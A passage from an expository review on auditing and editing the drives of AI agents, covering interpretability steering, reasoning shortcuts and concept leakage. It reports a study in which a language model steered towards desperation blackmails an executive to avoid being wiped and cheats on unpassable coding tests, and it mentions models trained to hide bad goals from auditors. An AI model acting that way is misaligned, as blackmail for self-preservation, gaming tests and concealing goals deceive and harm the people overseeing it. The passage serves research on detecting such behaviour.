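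The models that were hardest to audit had learned from example conversations and then had strong training against confessing. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models may be easier to audit than one that gradually develops a bad goal on its own, because narrow training may leave clearer traces.

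### Steering by emotion

Other researchers start with a concept and look for it inside the model. Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for character traits in *Persona vectors*. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did it for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They asked the model for 1,200 short stories about each emotion, averaged its internal activations over those stories, and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result is a *direction*, a pattern of activation associated with an emotion such as desperation. Adding this pattern to the model's activations while it runs is called *steering*.

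Steering changed the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and ranked the activities with Elo scores, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model processed the text about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would then be chosen 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

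The effects on behaviour were also large. In one test, the model discovers an affair by an executive who may be about to wipe it. With a small push towards "desperate", it blackmailed the executive in 72 per cent of runs; an equal push towards "calm" reduced the rate to 0. In another test, the model had to write code for tests it could not pass honestly. As Sofroniew and colleagues moved the "desperate" direction from strongly negative to strongly positive, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 per cent.

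In one transcript, the model steered towards desperation cheated while its writing stayed composed, so someone who read only the text would have missed the cause. A moderate push along the "angry" direction increased blackmail, but a stronger one reduced it, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage.

Pushing the model toward "calm" reduced both blackmail and cheating, but also made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users when they were wrong. Pushing it away from "calm" reduced the sycophancy but made the model needlessly harsh. An engineer could therefore use this direction to control one behaviour, but would have to check the others each time.

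These directions act more like MicroPsi's modulators than like drives. They also don't hold a lasting level. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the directions represent whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, which may belong to the user or a character in a story. A high "desperate" reading therefore doesn't establish that the model is acting desperately.

### Names given in advance and names found afterwards

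Designers of a hybrid agent name its variables before training, so an engineer can list every need written into it from the start, without collecting stories or guessing what to search for. In a learned agent, researchers find only what they look for. Sofroniew and colleagues could measure "desperate" because it was on their list of words, but a motive with no familiar name might be missing from any such list.

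But a hybrid's list of needs describes only its written part. Its network can misgeneralise just as a pure reward-learning agent's can, and Metoyer's agents ignored their task even though every need was written down. Comparing a hybrid whose designers have documented every drive with a learned agent that nobody has examined would also be unfair. Reading a learned agent takes more work, but the blackmail rates of 72 and 0 per cent are stronger evidence of a causal effect than exists for most written drives.

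Engineers can test a direction found in a network the same way they test a written drive, by adding or removing it while keeping the scene the same. Either way, they also need to repeat the test in situations that differ from training, as Langosco and colleagues did when they opened the wall.

Engineers can use both methods on one agent. After finding that the household robot's tidiness drive didn't cause it to tidy, they could search the policy network for a direction that responds to people, remove that direction, and check whether the robot still tidies when its owner walks in.

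## How a named drive loses its meaning, and what control costs

Before engineers can test a written drive, they have to know which parts of the agent a person wrote and which came from training. The main designs differ in which parts are written and which are trained.

| Design | Written by hand | Learned | Readable while it runs | Editable | Tested so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARION | Drives, gains, list of goals | Action networks, sometimes relevance weights | Drive strengths, current goal | Gains, baselines, goals | Fit to human data; different gains in a survival world |
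| MicroPsi and OpenPsi | Needs, set points, modulator formulas | Which situations satisfy which needs | Needs, modulators, active goal | Weight, gain, loss, decay | Whether emotions fit the scene |
| Conversational OpenPsi | Needs, acts, scoring formula | A language model's text, habits | Needs, chosen act | Weights, targets | Nothing yet |
| Homeostatic reinforcement learning | Needs, set points, drive formula | Policy | Need levels, total drive | Set points and terms, often with retraining | An added drive term, a stuck need, a reset action |
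| Reward machines | Steps, their order, rewards | Policy, often the event detector | Current step | Steps and their order | Success with and without a machine; new combinations of steps |
| e-MDB | Built-in needs (a language model writes the rest) | World model, goals | Every drive and its value | Drive expressions, weights | Validity of the drives; one robot task |
| ValuePlanner | Seven values, weights, action rules | The language model's judgement | Subgoals, plan, weights | Weights | Weights shifted in steps |
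| LeCun's design | Intrinsic cost, guardrails | World model, critic, habits | Each cost term and its weight | Cost terms, weights | Nothing yet |
| Agents trained on reward alone | Reward function, outside the agent | Everything inside the agent | Whatever researchers manage to find | Directions found in the network | Changed worlds, steering |

### Between the sensor and the motor

A drive with a clear definition can stop explaining behaviour at several points:

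- Perception can feed it the wrong number. The robot with only its own microphone kept vacuuming because the closed nursery door hid the crying from its distress drive.
- Adding everything into one number can move the target. A bonus for docking made the robot charge past its written set point.
- The learned policy or critic can settle on poor behaviour. Metoyer's agents kept their needs low and left the puzzle unsolved, although solving it would have earned them more.
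- A language model can interpret a word differently from the designers. ValuePlanner's model works out afresh what "stewardship" requires for every plan.
- The drives can change after someone has checked them. MetaMo's stability condition allows update rules that gradually undo an engineer's correction.

Several of these examples are hypothetical. Researchers have measured similar problems better in neurosymbolic learning, where a neural network turns an image into named concepts and written rules turn those concepts into an answer. Most of that work is on classifying images, so it shows how a concept can represent something other than what its name says, but not how often this happens to drives.

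### The right answer from the wrong concepts

People usually train a neurosymbolic system on correct answers alone, because labelling every concept is expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a system can learn a *reasoning shortcut*, in which it gives accurate answers that obey its rules but attaches the wrong meanings to its concepts.

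Their main example is a car with the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". Suppose its network labels red lights as pedestrians and pedestrians as red lights. Someone then installs the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the way.

| Scene | The network's label | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, empty road | "Pedestrian" | Stops, correctly | Stops, though it could go |
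| Pedestrian, no red light | "Red light" | Stops, correctly | Drives on |

Nobody could ever detect the swap from the car's driving record. The swap becomes dangerous only when somebody edits the rules, even though writing the rules down was supposed to make editing them safe.

More examples of the same kind don't help either. There are four combinations of red light and pedestrian, and three of them mean "stop". A network that recognises the empty road correctly can give each of the other three scenes any of the three "stop" labels, so 3³ = 27 labellings fit a complete training set, and only one of them is intended.

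Two drives that call for the same action can be confused in the same way. Suppose the household robot learns from examples when to go over to someone, under the rule that it should go if the person is lonely or needs help. If its network has swapped the names and an owner who finds the robot clingy switches off "lonely", the robot will still come over when someone is lonely but will ignore calls for help.

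How much room there is for shortcuts depends on the rules and the examples. Marconato and colleagues use a network that reads handwritten digits and learns only from their sums. It sees a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. It could read the 4 as any digit from 0 to 9, as long as it reads the 5 as whatever is left over, and it could read the 3 as anything from 0 to 5. That makes 10 × 6 = 60 possible readings. One of them takes 4 for 3, 5 for 6, 3 for 1 and 2 for 4. Further training signals narrow the choice:

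| What the network learns from | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The two sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The two sums and the two products | 4 |
| The two sums, plus 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

In a problem with four digits, exchanging 4 with 5, 3 with 2, or both changes neither the sum nor the product, so three wrong readings survive. Marconato and colleagues study such shortcuts but missed these, writing that sums and products together leave only the intended reading.

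A network can also satisfy the rule "if P, then Q" by always predicting that P is false, as *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes. A robot trained to obey "if someone is distressed, comfort them" could comply perfectly by never detecting distress.

### How often shortcuts appear

In an earlier study, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained three neurosymbolic systems on every possible combination of concepts. They kept only runs with nearly perfect answers, 30 per system. Every run learned a shortcut when the task was to decide whether three bits added up to an odd number, and between 83 and 100 per cent of runs did when it was to add two digits. When the network processed each bit or digit separately, no run learned a shortcut on either task.

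Separate processing did not ensure that the systems recognised digits correctly when the training data left gaps. In another task, the systems saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and the digits in each pair were either both even or both odd. A network can confuse even digits with odd ones and still get these sums right, since 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 are both 12. Marconato and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false detections. The systems scored 85 to 99 on the sums but at most 0.3 on the digits.

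*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) explains why training doesn't correct this. A shortcut already has the best possible score on the training data, so the usual learning procedure doesn't push the model away from it.

The most realistic test used photographs of traffic, with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible driving actions. Most of these results come from DeepProbLog, a system that uses probabilistic logic to get from concepts to answers:

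| Training | Score on actions | Score on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Plus a term that encourages varied concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Plus labels for the concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Plus both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| A different model, with extra unnamed concepts | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Labelling a few examples can work very well in simple settings. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) trains a network to place each image at a point in an abstract space, and uses labelled examples to mark a centre for each concept. The closer a new image is to a centre, the more likely the network is to assign it that concept. With one labelled image per digit, DeepProbLog's concept score on the even-and-odd task rose from 4 to 96. On the traffic photographs, 126 labelled images raised it only from 8 to 16. The starting score of 8 is far below the 39.4 in the table,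 so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but 16 is still poor.

Another approach is to look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules, such as when the rules treat a red light and a pedestrian the same way. Its method searches for every shortcut the rules allow and adds constraints until none is left. This works only if people can change the rules, and Marconato and colleagues point out that nobody can add a constraint to arithmetic.

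For agents, the closest evidence comes from reward machines. Marconato and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which an agent had to reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. Because the order didn't matter, the agent could swap the two names and still earn full reward. The study found a very large number of possible shortcuts like this in task descriptions that researchers commonly use. The shortcuts did no harm on the original task, but they could cause harm when the agent reused the concepts in other tasks. For example, if an engineer edited that reward machine to require the gem first, the agent might go for the pickaxe instead.

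### A variable that carries more than its name

A variable's name can also be accurate without covering everything the variable contains. Concept bottleneck models are networks that first predict named concepts, often from labelled examples, and then base their answer on those predictions. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the usual training requires each variable to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information, a problem called *concept leakage*. In the worst case, one variable could encode the whole image. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that gets better at identifying men by storing the name of a basketball team in the variable "young".

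Suppose a learned network estimates the household robot's tidiness drive and trains together with the policy. With eight objects on the floor, the network outputs 0.40 when nobody is in the room and 0.41 when someone is. The policy learns to tidy only at 0.41, because people praise the robot when they see it tidying. Both values are good estimates, and the status screen rounds them to 0.4. If an engineer replaces 0.41 with the exact value, 0.40, the robot stops tidying.

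A drive defined by a fixed formula can't pick up hidden information in this way, as long as training can't change the formula or the detector that feeds it. This favours e-MDB's written expressions over a version of CLARION in which a language model estimates the stimulus.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as accuracy beyond what the true concepts allow. Suppose a perfect reasoner who knew only the true concepts would be right 80 per cent of the time. If the model is right 88 per cent of the time, the extra 8 points must come from other information in the variables. The measure doesn't work for models that have a separate, legitimate channel for additional information.

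Leakage matters most when people try to correct the model. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The models had 50 named concepts and a channel for unnamed information. The researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one at a time, in 512 random orders.

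Models trained with an existing method predicted well once every concept was correct, but in 91.2 per cent of the correction sequences, the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for any single correction that increases the error, which cut the figure to 51.4 per cent. A sequence counted as harmful however small the increase, and the increases were small. The average worst case fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004 on their measure of error.

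Correcting one part of a network can do harm because the rest has adapted to its mistakes. If a robot's distress detector always reads 0.2 too low, the policy may learn to respond more strongly to make up for it. If an engineer then fixes the detector, the robot overreacts. Verghese and colleagues proved that the damage from a correction can be arbitrarily large, even when two conditions that an earlier paper proposed as safeguards hold almost perfectly.

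Other remedies aim to keep the extra information out. Almudévar and colleagues train each variable towards a fixed value for each state of its concept, such as 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", which leaves less room for other information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) also penalises extra information, and reports that accuracy then rose steadily as simulated users corrected more groups of concepts.

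### What control costs

The most basic drawback is that people can edit only what somebody thought to list. Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge this in a small way by ending their formal list of conversational needs with an ellipsis. In simulated data, Verghese and colleagues found that the more the answer depended on concepts missing from the list, the more often corrections made the predictions worse. If the household robot's behaviour depends partly on an unlisted wish for praise, edits to its listed drives will probably have less predictable effects too.

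Designers can leave room for unlisted motives by adding unnamed variables. The last model in the traffic table did this and had the best concept score and nearly the best action score. But part of its behaviour depends on variables that nobody can read or deliberately edit.

Written categories are also rigid. According to Almudévar and colleagues, people can usually edit a concept bottleneck model only if its concepts are yes-or-no, so a concept with five possible values becomes five separate questions. Human concepts seem to be more flexible. Silver and Mitchell note that the brain's activity for "tomato" might differ depending on whether a person thinks of eating it or throwing it. Mikeda and Goertzel add some flexibility by defining new labels as combinations of existing modulators. "Teaching mode", for example, might be high resolution, moderate dominance and raised focus. But an engineer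 who edits teaching mode changes three modulators that affect everything else the agent does.

Evidence on task performance is mixed. In the traffic experiment, labelling the concepts raised the concept score by 21 points but lowered the action score by 3.2. Bad labels may explain some of that loss, because many of the concepts needed for turning left were wrongly annotated. The bird models' accuracy was 78.1 per cent after both kinds of additional training, compared with 77.9 per cent before. *Prism* (2026) also found no measurable loss in a Go-playing agent that chooses its moves through a set of discrete concepts. Written needs can also improve performance, as they did in Metoyer's DoorKey puzzle when the agent had no way to reset them.

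The labelling work is easier to estimate. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's 126 traffic images, each with 21 yes-or-no labels, required 2,646 judgements for a concept score of 16. Missing labels can lower scores. In a task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog scored 94 when every concept had a labelled example, 65 when one had none and 42 when two had none. Marconato and colleagues warn that in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut means labelling every combination of concepts. For 21 yes-or-no concepts, that is 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, combinations.

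### Finding faults with a partial map

Written structure can save a lot of work when something goes wrong, even if some of the names are unreliable. Suppose the household robot ignores a request for the parcel. An engineer can check whether the robot registered the request, whether its affiliation drive went up, which goal it selected and whether the policy followed that goal. A robot trained on reward alone doesn't have these separate steps to check. If the drive went up but the robot still selected docking, the problem is in the weights or the choice of goal, and nobody needs to retrain the policy.

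Marconato and colleagues also point out that a system with shortcuts is still useful if people only want accurate answers that obey the rules. The owner of a robot that does its job well might never notice or care that the names of its drives are swapped. The swap matters when somebody relies on the names, as an engineer does when looking for a fault. If the log reads "lonely" when someone needs help, the engineer will check the wrong drive.

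Marconato and colleagues describe a method called *bears* that could help identify which names to distrust. It trains five to ten networks on the same task and pushes them to use different concepts. In the traffic example, the networks would agree about green lights but disagree about red lights and pedestrians, because the training data doesn't settle which is which. People can then label the disputed concepts first. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since all the networks could have learned the same wrong meaning.

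### Predict, edit, measure, repeat

A convincing test of a written drive would have four steps:

1. Predict. Before changing anything, the engineer writes down which choices should change, in which direction, and which should stay the same.
2. Edit. The engineer changes one drive and nothing else.
3. Measure. The robot faces many situations, including some that break up the usual patterns, such as a messy room with nobody in it.
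4. Repeat. The robot goes on learning with the edited drive, and the engineer measures again.

Suppose an engineer lowers the household robot's energy set point from 80 to 60 and tests it in 100 situations. These results are invented:

| | Prediction | Just after the edit | After another month of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations where the robot should now fetch the parcel first | 40 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
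| Other situations where its choice changes | 0 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 15 of 60 |

Just after the edit, the drive looks faithful and controllable. A month later the robot has mostly gone back to docking first, perhaps because its owners still praise it for being on the dock. An engineer who stopped after the third step would have missed this change and kept trusting the drive.

If a language model interprets the drive, the engineer should also try renaming it, as with "stewardship". Verghese and colleagues' results suggest trying edits to several drives in different orders, because a set of changes that works as a whole can do harm when only some of them have been made.

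Passing the test would still not prove that a variable contains only what its name suggests. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), poor results after people correct the concepts are a sure sign of leakage, but good results don't rule it out. The choice of edit matters too. In one *Prism* test, the agent made random moves whenever a particular concept was active. For one concept, active in 15.4 per cent of positions, this cut the agent's win rate from 100 to 51.8 per cent. The drop shows that good moves matter in those positions, but not what the concept means. Another *Prism* test is closer to what is needed for a drive, because it replaced the concept in each of 500 positions with five alternatives and counted how often the chosen move changed.

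No experiment on the designs in the first table has combined all four steps. Metoyer made the most careful predictions but trained new agents for each condition instead of editing trained ones. Yoshida and Man also changed the drive before training. Sun's group changed CLARION's gains and measured survival. Zhang and colleagues shifted ValuePlanner's weights and measured the gain in each value. Creus Castanver and colleagues gave a trained policy a new reward machine. Sofroniew and colleagues edited a network directly by steering it, without any written drive. Dulberg and colleagues came closest to the fourth step because their agents kept learning after one need got stuck, but the experiment changed the need's level, not its definition.

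Nobody has reported editing a drive in MicroPsi, the conversational OpenPsi design, e-MDB or LeCun's architecture and measuring the result. For e-MDB, an easy start would be to change the red apple's target position. ValuePlanner's language model doesn't learn between plans, so the fourth step for ValuePlanner would be to replace GPT-4.1 with a newer model and see whether the same weights still produce the same character.
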